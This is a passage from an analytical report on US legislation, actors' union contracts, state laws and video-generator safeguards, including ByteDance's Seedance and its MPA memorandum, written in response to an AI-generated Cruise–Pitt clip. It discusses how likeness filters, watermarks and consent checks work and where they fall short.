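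Marsha Blackburn, one of the bill's main sponsors, tried to include it in a larger agreement with the White House. The package would have blocked some state laws on AI and child safety in return for federal rules on both and on age verification. Likeness had already been an obstacle to a similar deal in 2025, when Blackburn and Ted Cruz negotiated a five-year halt to state regulation of AI. Their compromise exempted some likeness laws, but Blackburn withdrew her support because she thought it still left creators exposed. She had reason to worry about Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which was only a year old. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the halt.

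The 2026 package did not succeed either. Cruz told President Trump in the Oval Office that it had no realistic path through the Senate, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico. On 30 September, Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the NO FAKES Act by itself through unanimous consent, which avoids a formal vote but fails if any senator objects. Cruz objected, although he had supported the bill in committee, and said he was happy to work with Blackburn on it.

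No further attempt to pass it in November had come to light by 5 December.

### Do people need a new federal right?

SAG-AFTRA bases its case for the bill on consent. *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures* (Fuster, 2026) reported two days before the committee vote that more than 16,000 people had signed the union's open letter asking Congress to pass the bill. The clip illustrates the gap the union wants to close. A living actor's rights currently depend heavily on whether the person using the likeness sold something and in which state the actor can sue, while the bill would give an actor in any state the same basic claim.

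On 21 November, Bryan Lourd, chief executive of the talent agency Creative Artists Agency (CAA), published an essay in The New York Times supporting the bill. He argued that existing principles of copyright and licensing should extend to the AI era (Galindo, 2026, *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*). An agency earns more when its clients can charge for their replicas, but that does not make Lourd wrong. A company has to license a film before selling copies of it, so it is reasonable to ask why it should be able to generate the film's star for free.

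The bill borrows licences and removal notices from copyright law, but it has no defence as flexible as fair use, under which a judge weighs the purpose of a use, its effect on the market and other factors. Because the comparison with copyright is weaker here, Lourd's argument supports a federal right better than it supports the bill's particular list of exceptions.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, rejects the bill altogether. EFF's *Tell Congress* (2026) calls for targeting the real privacy harms of AI replicas and objects to adding another layer of censorship to existing legal and voluntary removal systems. But the existing legal systems would have done little for Cruise or Pitt. The actors cannot send a copyright notice over films they do not own, and the clip contains nothing sexual, so removal rules for intimate images do not cover it. X could remove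 the clip voluntarily, but the actors could not force it to.

EFF also says the bill would create a property right in a person's look, voice and "general style". It is wrong about style, at least for the committee's text, which covers only a highly realistic and readily identifiable voice or visual likeness. Under that text, a user could still generate an invented actor who runs across rooftops the way Tom Cruise does.

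### Would it suppress lawful speech?

The more serious objection is that the bill would also remove videos that the Constitution protects. The free-speech group FIRE argued that almost all of the replicas covered by an earlier version were fully protected speech. Daily Journal's *The NO FAKES Act is urgent, carefully crafted and constitutionally sound* argues that the First Amendment gives nobody a right to take a person's identity and create a "market substitute for their labor". That argument is strong against a studio that generates a two-hour film starring Cruise to avoid paying him, but weak against a free 15-second post, which the bill also covers.

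Cruz asked whether satire from sites such as The Onion, or the AI-generated images and videos that Trump regularly shares, could break the law. Blackburn replied that the bill posed no threat to free speech and presented it as a way to stop online scams. Her reply does not really answer the question, because the bill is not limited to scams or deception. The bill's exception for satire is a better answer. Also, most of what The Onion publishes is written text, which cannot be a digital replica.

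That exception applies only if the replica's use is "consistent with the public interest in bona fide commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, or parody". The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, points out that the First Amendment contains no such limits, and that an offended politician could argue that a joke was made in bad faith or served no public interest. It also objects that the list is closed, so a new kind of legitimate work would not be covered. A judge should still protect such a work under the Constitution, but its maker might have to pay for a long lawsuit first.

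Amy Bos of the technology industry group NetChoice told Roll Call that the bill gives platforms a financial incentive to remove lawful content. The bill contains some protection against this. Anyone who knowingly sends a false notice, or fails to consider the exceptions in good faith, would owe at least $25,000. A platform that reasonably but wrongly believed a video was not a digital replica would owe only the claimant's actual damages.

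This last protection has a large gap because it does not cover a platform's reasonable belief that a replica is satire. If X received a notice about a generated video in which Cruise and Pitt stop fighting and argue over which studio owns their faces, it would know that the video was a replica. Its only reason to leave the video up would be that it seemed to be satire. If a court later disagreed, X's reasonable belief would not reduce the fixed damages. X could avoid the risk by deleting the video, and the bill would not penalise it for deleting too much.

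The person who made the satire could send a counter-notice, but would have to visit a notary and reveal an address to someone who may be about to sue. Even if X agreed to restore the video, it would have to wait at least 14 days, which is too late for a joke about an election the following week.

Bos and Cruz therefore have a good argument for changing the bill but a weaker one for abandoning it. Congress could extend the protection for reasonable mistakes to cover mistakes about the exceptions, and add a general defence for speech protected by the First Amendment. Neither change would remove Pitt's claim over a plain imitation. The Democratic senator Chris Coons, the bill's lead sponsor, defended it against Cruz as the "most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is", citing its hearings and committee work. Those show how much time Congress has spent on the bill, but its text still has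 these gaps.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Cruz told the Senate that his own law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, was the only major AI legislation this Congress had enacted. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people, whether real or AI-generated, without their consent. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim.

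An intimate image is one that shows nudity or sexual conduct, so even a realistic video of two clothed men fighting on a rooftop does not qualify. The talking version does not qualify either, because a false confession to murder is not an intimate image and the law does not cover reputational damage. If someone used Seedance to put Pitt's face into a sex scene, the law would apply to the person who published it, and Pitt could demand that platforms remove it.

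The law also gives victims no right to sue. Prosecutors enforce the criminal part, and the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection agency, enforces the platforms' duty to remove images. The NO FAKES Act would let the person in the video sue for damages. Its exceptions for satire, news and other speech would not apply to sexually explicit replicas.

### The end of this Congress

The NO FAKES Act will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses have passed it. If it lapses, its supporters would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. The Senate bill was still waiting for a vote by the full chamber. The House version, H.R. 8915, went to committee on 20 May, and BillTrack50's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* lists no later step.

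Blackburn could ask for unanimous consent again, but Cruz could object again. Senate leaders could schedule an ordinary vote, though a determined opponent can usually delay it for several days and force supporters to find 60 votes. They could also attach the text to a larger bill that Congress has to pass before it adjourns. With a month left and no reported agreement with Cruz, the bill looks unlikely to become law this year.

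If Congress passed the bill in December, it would take effect 180 days later and apply only to conduct after its enactment. So Pitt could not use it to sue Robinson for the original February 2026 post. He could probably use it to make X remove copies still online, because leaving them up after a notice would be new conduct.

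## Consent under actors' union contracts

The NO FAKES Act would exempt contracts like SAG-AFTRA's film and television contract from its limits on licences. The union negotiates this contract with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the major studios and streaming services. The contract generally requires a studio to get an actor's consent before putting a replica of him in a film, even if the studio never uses his face to advertise anything. But it binds only companies that signed it, and nothing suggests that Robinson or ByteDance made the clip under it.

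Replicas were a central issue in the 2023 actors' strike, which lasted nearly four months. According to the Authors Guild's *SAG-AFTRA Agreement Establishes Important AI Safeguards*, the studios wanted to scan background performers, pay them for half a day and then use the scans for any purpose. DLA Piper (2023) reported that members ratified the settlement in December 2023 with 78.33 percent of votes in favour. The agreement, SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023), has separate rules for replicas made with an actor's participation, replicas made without it, and artificial performers who don't resemble any particular person.

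### When the studio has hired the actor

An employment-based digital replica is one that a producer makes with the physical participation of an actor it has hired, usually by scanning him, to show him in scenes he did not perform. The producer must get his consent first to scan him and then to use the replica. It must tell him about the scan 48 hours ahead, or when it hires him if that is later. His consent to the use must be based on a "reasonably specific description" of what the replica will do. He must sign or initial each consent separately from the other contract terms.

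The producer pays for the time the actor spends being scanned. If the producer then uses the replica in scenes the actor would otherwise have performed in person, the producer also pays him for the days those scenes would have taken. For example, an actor who earns $2,000 a day would get $8,000 for replica scenes that would have taken him four days. He would also get residuals, the further payments actors receive when a film is shown in additional markets.

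An actor receives no extra payment for a replica if his fee would have covered the work anyway, or if the replica appears in a scene he also performed himself. Backstage's *Unpacking SAG-AFTRA's New AI Regulations* gives the example of *An American Pickle*, in which Seth Rogen played two members of the same family. Rogen would have earned nothing more if a replica had played one of them beside him.

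Even though the studio owns the replica, it needs new consent from the actor and has to negotiate a new fee to use the replica in a different film. It can't obtain this consent when it first hires the actor, unless it hires him for a specific series of films such as a trilogy.

Some uses need no consent. A producer can make ordinary edits, including "an adjustment in dialogue", and alter a scene that remains substantially as scripted or performed. The rules on using replicas also do not apply to stunts that would seriously endanger a person.

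### When the studio has not hired him

A studio can also generate an actor from old films and photographs without his participation. The contract calls the result an independently created digital replica if viewers would clearly recognise the actor and it appears as a character. The studio has to negotiate with him and obtain his signed consent, again with a reasonably specific description of the use. It needs this consent before it exploits the replica, so it could apparently generate a scene before asking him.

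The 2023 contract set no minimum fee for these replicas. It also requires no consent if the First Amendment would protect the use, for example as satire or in a docudrama. This exception does not apply to replicas of actors the studio has hired. Under the exception, a studio could make many of the free-speech arguments available to Robinson, though an arbitrator would decide the dispute instead of a court.

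A synthetic performer looks like a real person but is not recognisable as any particular one, and no human provides the voice. No individual actor can consent to its use, so the producer has to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain over payment or other terms. The one exception is when a studio deliberately gives a synthetic performer a real actor's eyes, nose, mouth or ears by naming the actor and the feature in a prompt. The studio then needs the actor's consent if people could recognise the feature. This rule would cover a prompt for a hero with "Brad Pitt's eyes", but not one that produced the same eyes by describing them without using his name.

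Disputes over these rules go to arbitration, where the 2023 contract limits the remedy to money. An actor who wins cannot use arbitration to force a studio to remove his replica from a film.

### What changed in 2026

Negotiations over the next contract began in February 2026, the month the clip appeared, and ended in a tentative deal on 2 May, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*. Members ratified the deal on 4 June with 91.42 percent in favour (SAG-AFTRA, *Summer 2026*, 2026). Turnout was about 19 percent (Dalton, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, 2026).

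*ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (Association of Talent Agents, 2026) describes the new terms. The most useful change for actors covers replicas that studios can now build from footage shot for the film itself. The new contract makes clear that these replicas get the same protection as those made from scans. Otherwise, a studio could have argued that an actor it never scanned had not participated in making the replica.

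Producers must now pay at least an actor's minimum daily rate for an independently created replica, plus residuals if a human performance would have earned them. For films that start shooting in July 2027 or later, they will also need consent to use a replica to dub an actor into another language, which the 2023 contract let them do without it. Producers can't use a replica during a strike if its use requires consent and the actor could have refused to work.

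The new terms also require producers to protect replicas with reasonable security measures. A studio that transfers a replica to another company remains responsible for how that company treats it. The studio can end this responsibility only if the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer agrees in writing to follow the rules and accept arbitration. That agreement can extend the contract's rules to a company that never signed the contract.

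The terms on AI training are much weaker. A studio that licenses its films for training a commercial AI generator open to the public has to notify the union and discuss the licence on request, but it doesn't need the consent of the actors in the films.

### The Tilly tax

In 2025 the production company Particle6 introduced Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress. SAG-AFTRA responded by proposing a fee, called the "Tilly tax", that would make a synthetic performer cost as much as a human one. In *Actors union is bargaining for 'Tilly tax' on AI film characters*, Swezey (2026) reports that Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, said "the economic incentives" had to favour work for humans.

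If a role would pay an actor $10,000 and a studio could generate a synthetic performer for $1,000, the studio would save $9,000 by not hiring the actor. A Tilly tax would require the studio to pay another $10,000 into a fund, so the synthetic performer would cost $11,000, more than the actor.

The studios rejected the tax. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* cites two studio sources who called it a nonstarter because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. Instead, the producers agreed that they "do not intend" to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. It must add this value over both a real actor in person and a replica of that actor. If a producer breaks these commitments, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages greater than an actor's wages for the role.

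The comparison with a replica is a clever requirement because a replica can safely do a scene that a producer might call too dangerous for an actor, and an actor gets paid for it. Crabtree-Ireland also expects the bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, which would discourage a producer with a shooting schedule.

Still, this is a less certain deterrent than a tax. TheWrap reported that the two sides did not define "significant additional value", so a studio might persuade an arbitrator that a synthetic performer met the standard. Crabtree-Ireland argued that the uncertainty would deter studios. That may be true while studios are cautious, but a few early wins in arbitration would remove much of their risk.

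SAG-AFTRA's 2025 commercials contract shows that the union can at least win a financial penalty for the use of replicas. An advertiser that uses a replica instead of having an actor work in person must pay at least 1.5 times the minimum session fee, plus the usual fees for running the ad, according to ILN IP Insider's *New SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Is Now in Effect* (2025).

### AB 2602 and New York's version

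Actors also work for producers who have no union contract. California's AB 2602 protects some of them, and Proskauer's *California Enacts Generative AI Law Addressing Digital Replicas of Performers* explains that the settlement of the 2023 strike influenced it. Under the law, codified as Public.law's *Labor Code section 927*, a contract clause is unenforceable if it meets all three of these conditions:

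1. it allows a digital replica to do work that the person would otherwise have done in person;
2. it does not describe the intended uses in a reasonably specific way;
3. the person had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights nor a union whose contract expressly addresses replicas.

According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a vague clause remains enforceable if the use is consistent with the contract and with the fundamental character of the original recording. The committee also notes that having a lawyer makes such a clause enforceable only if the commercial terms are clear and conspicuous in a document that the person signed or initialled.

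Suppose an actor with no union or lawyer signs a contract for one day's work that lets the producer use his "actual or simulated" voice and likeness in any way, and the producer later generates ten more scenes with him. AB 2602 would make the clause unenforceable for those scenes, but he would still get his pay for the day he worked. If the clause had described the ten scenes, the law would not have helped him, however little he was paid for them.

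New York has had a nearly identical rule since January 2025, set out in the New York State Senate's *Contracts for the creation and use of digital replicas* (2025). It covers only replicas that an ordinary person could not readily tell from the real voice or likeness, as FindLaw's *Digital replica contracts* shows. The law voids only the clause that meets its conditions, although Lopez, Kelley and Mantrala, in *New York's Digital Replica Law and its Impact on Artificial Intelligence*, describe it as voiding the whole contract. Davis Wright Tremaine's *State Laws Regulating AI in Entertainment Industry* (2025) explains that California's law can apply to a contract of any age if the new performance dates from 2025 or later, while New York's applies only to contracts signed or changed since then.

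Neither law helps Cruise or Pitt against Robinson, because there is no contract clause to void. Both men presumably also have lawyers negotiate their film contracts, and AB 2602 mainly protects people who don't.

### How a studio could have made the same 15 seconds

If a studio bound by the 2026 contract had produced the rooftop fight, its obligations would have depended on whether it hired Cruise and Pitt and on whom they appeared to be playing.

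| What the studio does | What it must obtain | What it must pay |
|---|---|---|
| Hires both men and makes replicas of them | Each man's signed consent to the scan and to the scene | The days the scene would have taken, unless their fees cover it |
| Generates them as two fictional spies | Each man's signed consent, unless the First Amendment protects the use | A negotiated fee of at least the daily minimum, plus any residuals |
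| Generates them as themselves | Probably nothing under the replica rules | Probably nothing under the replica rules |
| Generates two fighters who resemble nobody | No actor's consent, but it must notify the union and bargain | Whatever it agrees with the union or an arbitrator awards |

A studio that hired Cruise and Pitt would need a business reason for scanning them, and each man's agreement would have to describe the scene, perhaps as a silent 15-second rooftop fight between the two. If Pitt refused, the studio could not make the scene. It would also need new consent for the version with dialogue, since inventing a confession to murder is much more than an adjustment. Cruise and Pitt might get no extra money under the union contract, because its rules on payment for replicas exclude actors employed under Schedule F, which covers people who receive a large flat fee for a film. They would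 have to negotiate any extra payment themselves.

The third row shows a surprising gap in the contracts. Crabtree-Ireland said in February that no studio bound by them could have made the fight without both actors' informed consent. But the 2023 definition of an independently created replica covers an actor "performing in the role of a character", not as himself, and the summary of the 2026 deal includes no change to this definition. Since Cruise and Pitt appear as themselves in the clip, a studio could argue that the rule does not apply. It would take a large risk with two actors it might want to hire, though, and state law would still apply.

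The studio would still have these duties if it used Seedance, because they do not depend on which program generates the scene. But the union could bring a claim only against the studio, not against ByteDance. SAG-AFTRA acknowledges in its *FAQs on AI* that it cannot control companies with which it has no bargaining relationship. Robinson could therefore post the video without the signed consent that a studio would have needed from both actors, and neither actor could take him to arbitration.

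### Actors with less bargaining power

Cruise and Pitt could probably have obtained most of these terms without a union. A studio that wants Cruise has no obvious substitute for him, so he can refuse to be scanned and still get the part, but an actor with two lines in the same film can't. According to the union's FAQs, a producer may refuse to hire someone who won't agree to a replica. The 2026 contract requires producers to have a business reason for a scan, but they don't automatically have to tell the actor what it is.

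SAG-AFTRA responds that studios already made scans a condition of employment, but less openly. Actors now learn about the scan in advance and can decide whether they want the job. They also get minimum pay for the replica's work and can refuse its use in a later film without losing the job they already have. These terms improve on the half-day's pay that studios reportedly offered in 2023, but the right to refuse protects actors much less when they need the work.

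Background actors have some additional protection. A studio can't use their replicas to avoid hiring the number of extras the contract covers for a scene. If a replica of an extra plays a larger role, the extra gets at least the minimum rate for that role. These rules do not apply to "tiling", which means copying extras across a shot to make a crowd look bigger.

The greater danger for lesser-known actors may be synthetic performers, because audiences rarely choose a film for the actors in minor roles. Hannan recounts that in October 2025 the television investor Kevin O'Leary promoted AI extras as a way to save millions of dollars. The Academy, which awards the Oscars, now accepts only performances by humans for its acting prizes, but Hannan points out that producers can still use AI for minor roles and extras. An individual actor can't refuse consent to a synthetic performer that resembles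 no real person. Only the union can object, and it would have to use a standard that the studios have not yet agreed to define.

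## Safeguards in the video tools and ByteDance's agreement with the studios

SAG-AFTRA can't take ByteDance to arbitration, and the NO FAKES Act would probably not make the company liable for what Seedance's users publish. Whether a stranger can generate Tom Cruise's face therefore depends largely on the limits ByteDance builds into its software. ByteDance has changed these limits several times since February 2026, and in August it reached an agreement with the MPA on protecting intellectual property in its AI tools.

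### What each safeguard can do for an actor

The maker of a video tool can block any prompt that names a particular person. This takes little computation and stops a request for Cruise before the model generates anything. But someone has to put each name on a list, so the filter helps film stars more than actors in minor roles. It also blocks some lawful requests, because it rejects every prompt that names Cruise, whether the user wants a satire about him or an imitation of his films.

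A toolmaker can also refuse uploads that contain real faces. The program only has to detect that a picture shows a real person, without identifying the person. This protects private people well, since a model usually can't produce their likenesses from a name alone. It protects Cruise less well, because the model may already have learned his face from its training data.

The most thorough check comes after generation. A program compares the faces in the finished video with reference pictures of people who have not consented, and withholds the video if it finds a match. This works whether the user supplied a name or a photograph. ByteDance would need something like this to obey a notice from Pitt under China's 2026 court guidance. The difficulty is deciding how close a match has to be, because a loose standard blocks strangers who look like Pitt and a strict one lets some good imitations through.

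A visible watermark shows viewers that AI made a video. An invisible one hides a pattern in the picture or sound that the toolmaker's software can detect. Content Credentials, a standard from the industry coalition C2PA, attach a signed record of a file's origin, though websites can lose the record when they process uploads. These marks are useful to an actor mainly as evidence, since they don't prevent anyone from making or posting a replica. If the rooftop clip carried an invisible mark linked to an account, ByteDance could determine whether Robinson generated it or, as No Film School says, a Chinese company did.

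An opt-in system reverses the usual rule: the tool generates a person's likeness only after that person has proved their identity and agreed. This puts the burden on the user who wants the likeness, not on the person who doesn't want to be depicted, as a list of forbidden names does.

Platforms can also look for replicas after people post them. In October 2025 YouTube began offering a detection tool to creators who earn money on the site. Creators supply identification and a short video of their face. YouTube then looks for the face in its own uploads, but not in posts on other sites such as X, and creators can ask YouTube to remove any replica it finds.

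Searching for one face among millions of videos also produces many false matches. Suppose a platform checks a million videos, 100 of which contain an AI-generated likeness of Cruise, and its software finds 95 percent of those and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest. It would flag 95 videos with the likeness and about 1,000 without it, so fewer than one flag in ten would be correct. Someone would have to review the flagged videos before removing any, and decide which of the correctly flagged ones were satire.

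The table shows what each safeguard could have done in February under the two accounts of how the clip came about.

| Safeguard | If Robinson typed only the actors' names | If someone uploaded their pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing named people | Stops the clip | Helps only if the prompt names them too |
| Refusing real faces in uploads | No effect | Stops the clip |
| Checking the output | Stops the clip if the program recognises either face | The same |
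| Watermarks and provenance data | Help to label and trace the clip | The same |
| Opt-in consent | Stops the clip only if the system also covers names | Stops the clip |
| Likeness detection on a platform | Finds copies after posting | The same |

### The voice feature and the February pledge

Pan Tianhong, who runs a popular Chinese video channel, found that Seedance 2.0 could imitate his voice from a photograph of his face, although he had given it no recording. The most likely explanation is that the model had trained on his many online videos and learned to connect his face with his voice. ByteDance suspended the feature before Hollywood complained, around 10 February, the day Robinson posted the clip.

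Film stars had even more to fear from this feature than Pan did, because their faces and voices appear together in so much footage. One still photograph might have been enough to imitate both a star's face and voice. It is not known whether the talking version of the fight, which Robinson posted about a day later, used the feature.

ByteDance's pledge of 15 February covered likeness as well as intellectual property, according to Screen Daily, so it went further than the studios' copyright complaints. But it included no specific measures or dates.

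The MPA replied that it needed "far more than general statements", Axios reported. Senators Blackburn and Welch called the pledge "a delay tactic" in the letter published by Blackburn's office. By then ByteDance had reportedly postponed the model's release outside China. Atlas Cloud (2026), which sells access to AI models, dates the pause to mid-March.

### Limits in the spring rollout

The pause was short. CapCut's *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0* (2026) says that ByteDance first offered the model to some paying CapCut users in seven countries, including Brazil, Indonesia and Mexico. ByteDance then added more markets on 25 and 28 March, Japan on 31 March and the United States on 7 April.

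The new version could not make videos from images or footage containing real faces. The Next Web's *ByteDance adds watermarking and IP guardrails to Seedance 2.0* (2026) called this a direct response to the February controversy. This restriction would have stopped the process Peterson described, but not a prompt that only named the actors.

CapCut says it also blocks prompts that violate its policies and reviews generated videos before users see them. These measures could cover a prompt asking for Cruise, since CapCut says it wants to prevent unauthorised use of people's likenesses. However, the only technology it describes for blocking specific kinds of output concerns intellectual property, and it does not say that it refuses actors' names or compares finished videos with their faces. It also describes the ban on uploading real faces only as a restriction "in this initial rollout".

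CapCut adds a visible watermark, Content Credentials and an invisible watermark that it says can identify a video even after someone alters it elsewhere. The Next Web linked these marks to the European Union's AI Act, which requires companies to put machine-readable marks on generated content. That requirement concerns disclosure, so a video of Pitt can meet it even if he never agreed to the use of his likeness.

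ByteDance had an outside company test the safeguards before the rollout. But The Next Web reported that other testers had obtained "likeness-adjacent" characters, who evoke a real person without exactly reproducing him. The person might still have a legal claim over some of these characters. Vanna White, for example, won her case over a robot that resembled her far less than a near-copy of Cruise would resemble him. However, a filter that blocked everything reminiscent of Cruise would also block many invented action heroes.

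The safeguards could make it harder for an actor to prove that ByteDance acted knowingly under California's section 3344. If Seedance refused nearly every request for Cruise but fulfilled one, ByteDance could say that it had tried to prevent the video and did not know about it. Cruise could answer that a company that could recognise his face well enough to block it must have known that its model could generate his face. Both arguments are reasonable, and a court would probably look at how ByteDance responded once notified of a particular video.

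### How a person gives consent

ByteDance does let users put a real person in a video if the person passes an identity check. ComfyUI's *Seedance 2.0 Real Human*, the documentation for a program in which users build image and video workflows, explains the steps:

1. The user uploads a portrait and receives a link from ByteDance.
2. The person in the portrait opens the link and completes a liveness check, which confirms that a live person is in front of the camera. This takes less than a minute.
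3. ByteDance issues one identifier for the person and another for the picture, which the user can then use to make videos.
4. If the user uploads another picture of the same person, ByteDance compares it with the original check. If the faces match, no new check is necessary.

This would have been a serious obstacle for anyone who had photographs of Cruise and Pitt but no access to either man. ComfyUI says verification is required before "any real person" can appear, but the process begins with an uploaded portrait, so it is unclear what happens when a user types only a name.

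The check is stricter than the law in one way. A reader who described himself as a visual effects producer complained on ComfyUI's blog that an actor had to take part in the check himself, even if he had consented in writing to a particular project. A studio with a signed contract with Pitt could therefore be unable to use his face until he completed the check.

In another way, the check is much weaker than the union's contracts, which tie an actor's consent to a particular use. ByteDance's check verifies the person's identity, which the user can then reuse. An actor who passed the check for a video of a rooftop fight would not have approved one in which he confesses to murder, but nothing in the steps above would let the software distinguish the two. He would need a separate contract with the user to control how his likeness is used.

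### Seedance through other companies

Many people use Seedance through other companies' programs, which connect to the model. In the spring, *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* said it was unclear whether CapCut's safeguards extended to videos made this way. This matters for actors because a limit in only one app does little to reduce the number of replicas.

At least one limit seems to apply more widely. The reseller apiyi tells customers that Seedance 2.0 rejects reference images with realistic human faces, and that this restriction is "upstream", meaning ByteDance imposes it and the reseller can't turn it off. A celebrity's face requires a liveness check there too. According to apiyi, Seedance 2.5 follows the same rules for faces, and either version may mistake a realistic invented face for a real person's.

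Apiyi's description covers only uploaded faces in the service it resells, so it does not prove that every other provider has the same safeguards. CapCut's visible watermark and its review of prompts and finished videos may be features of the app, and another company might not have them. An actor trying to hold ByteDance to its February promise would need to know which safeguards are part of the model's service everywhere and which belong to CapCut.

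### Seedance 2.5 and the August test

ByteDance launched Seedance 2.5 on 31 July, first on Jimeng, Doubao Pro and some other platforms. ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026) says the new model can generate 30 seconds at a time, twice as long as the rooftop clip, and can extend a video to several minutes. It accepts up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips at once, more than three times as many of each as version 2.0, and allows more precise editing. These improvements make convincing replicas more useful to filmmakers, so any failure of the safeguards could do more harm to actors.

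According to WorldPing's *After Chaos Of Cruise Vs Pitt AI Deepfakes*, the trade publication Deadline reported in August that research had found the new version "successfully blocking" attempts to copy Hollywood's intellectual property. The Russian site PlayGround.ru said in *Seedance 2.5 Has Begun Blocking Deepfakes of Cruise and Pitt* that ByteDance seemed to have kept its promise to strengthen its protections.

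This is encouraging and is the best evidence so far that ByteDance has dealt with requests like Robinson's. But WorldPing's brief doesn't identify the researchers or give the number of requests or the share that Seedance refused. Those details would make a large difference. A test with the names of 20 famous actors would reveal little about less famous ones, as would a test of Marvel characters about actors appearing as themselves, and results from one app might not apply to another.

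Even a high refusal rate can let many replicas through. If users requested 10,000 videos of Cruise a day and Seedance refused 99 percent of them, it would still generate 100. One clip was enough to start the dispute in February. The researchers would also have to test lawful requests, such as obvious satire, to learn how much legitimate work the filters block.

### The memorandum of 17 August

On 17 August the MPA and ByteDance announced a memorandum of understanding. *Hollywood studios group signs AI deal with ByteDance* (Speight, 2026) described it as the first of its kind, and Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026) summarises it as a "shared framework" for maintaining strong guardrails. The memorandum covers Seedance, the image generator Seedream and similar models, on services including CapCut, Dreamina, TikTok and TikTok's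 US joint venture. The two sides had been talking since shortly after the MPA's February letter.

The agreement is between the MPA and ByteDance. Charles Rivkin, speaking for the studios, called copyright "a cornerstone of the film and television industry", and ByteDance's general counsel, John Rogovin, promised "meaningful protections for rightsholders". Neither mentioned actors, voices, likenesses or SAG-AFTRA in his statement.

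MLex's *ByteDance, US MPA agree AI safeguards to protect film, TV intellectual property* (2026) describes the commitment as cooperation on protecting "copyrighted film and television content". Together with Rivkin's remark about copyright, this strongly suggests that the agreement is about the studios' works. However, the announcement repeatedly uses the broader term "intellectual property", which could include an actor's face, since some American courts, including the Third Circuit in Karen Hepp's case, treat the right of publicity as intellectual property. Speight's article also has a photograph of Cruise and Pitt, with a caption saying that the agreement seeks to avoid "this type of infringement".

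ByteDance's obligations under the agreement are not public. Knapp (2026) noted in *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok* that the two sides did not readily share specific details. According to TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026), the MPA says on its website that ByteDance took its feedback and added new guardrails, but it is unclear from this whether the guardrails recognise actors' faces.

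The Next Web's *ByteDance signs a copyright pact with Hollywood's MPA* calls the agreement voluntary and warns that ByteDance could quietly loosen guardrails that outsiders cannot assess. It also points out that the deal mainly addresses the complaint about what Seedance generates and leaves open whether ByteDance trained it on the studios' films. The agreement is not a licence, so it is not clear that ByteDance is paying for any such training.

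A memorandum of understanding can be a binding contract if its wording shows that the parties meant it to be, but companies often use one to record their intentions without creating legal duties. Even if this one is binding, Cruise and Pitt are not parties to it. An outsider can generally enforce an American contract only if the parties intended it to benefit him, and nothing in the announcement suggests that they did. If ByteDance broke its promises, the studios could still sue for copyright infringement, but the actors would have only the uncertain claims they had in February.

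The actors may still benefit indirectly from filters that protect the studios' characters. Paramount owns the *Mission: Impossible* films, in which Cruise plays the spy Ethan Hunt. A filter that prevents users from generating Hunt probably has to recognise Cruise's face, so it might also block other videos of him. But the men in the rooftop fight were not playing any studio's characters, so a filter based on familiar costumes, names and settings could miss them.

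This indirect protection could also disappear if the studios' interests changed. If Paramount later licensed Hunt to ByteDance, for example, ByteDance would have a reason to let users generate him, and Cruise would have to rely on his own rights to object, as the two actors from *Cheers* did. Disney's deal with OpenAI avoided this problem by excluding actors' likenesses, but an agreement between ByteDance and the studios alone gives actors no assurance that a future licence would exclude theirs.

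### OpenAI's statement with Bryan Cranston

OpenAI had already dealt directly with an actor over the same problem. It launched the Sora 2 video generator and its app on 30 September 2025 with an opt-in system for living people. Users recorded a short video of themselves speaking and turning their heads, then chose who could put them in videos. They could later withdraw permission or remove a video that included them.

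The system did not work reliably at first. Users generated videos with the face and voice of the actor Bryan Cranston, who had not opted in, and he took the matter to SAG-AFTRA. On 20 October, Cranston, the union, OpenAI and several talent agencies issued a joint statement. OpenAI expressed regret, said it had strengthened its guardrails and promised to respond quickly to complaints. It also repeated that people should decide whether and how its tool could simulate them.

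This statement offered actors more than ByteDance's memorandum does, because Cranston and his union took part in it, it dealt explicitly with voice and likeness, and it made consent the starting point. Performers who found replicas of themselves could cite OpenAI's promise to the company. But the statement did not give them a new right to sue, and Cranston's experience is a reason not to assume that an opt-in rule works once a company announces it.

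OpenAI's promise also lost most of its practical value in March 2026, when the company said it would discontinue the Sora app and the service through which other companies used the model. Daily users had fallen from about a million to under 500,000, while Sora reportedly cost about $1 million a day to run, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. The Next Web reported that the Disney deal collapsed as well. An actor who had set his permissions in Sora could not transfer them to Seedance or any other generator.

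Users also have alternatives to Seedance. In April, HappyHorse-1.0, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 1,444 for videos made from text on Arena AI, compared with 1,460 for Seedance 2.0. Arena AI's ratings come from people who choose between two videos without knowing which model made which. Under the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer Seedance's video only about 52 percent of the time. Alibaba is not a party to the MPA's memorandum, and it does not have to refuse a request because Seedance has refused it.
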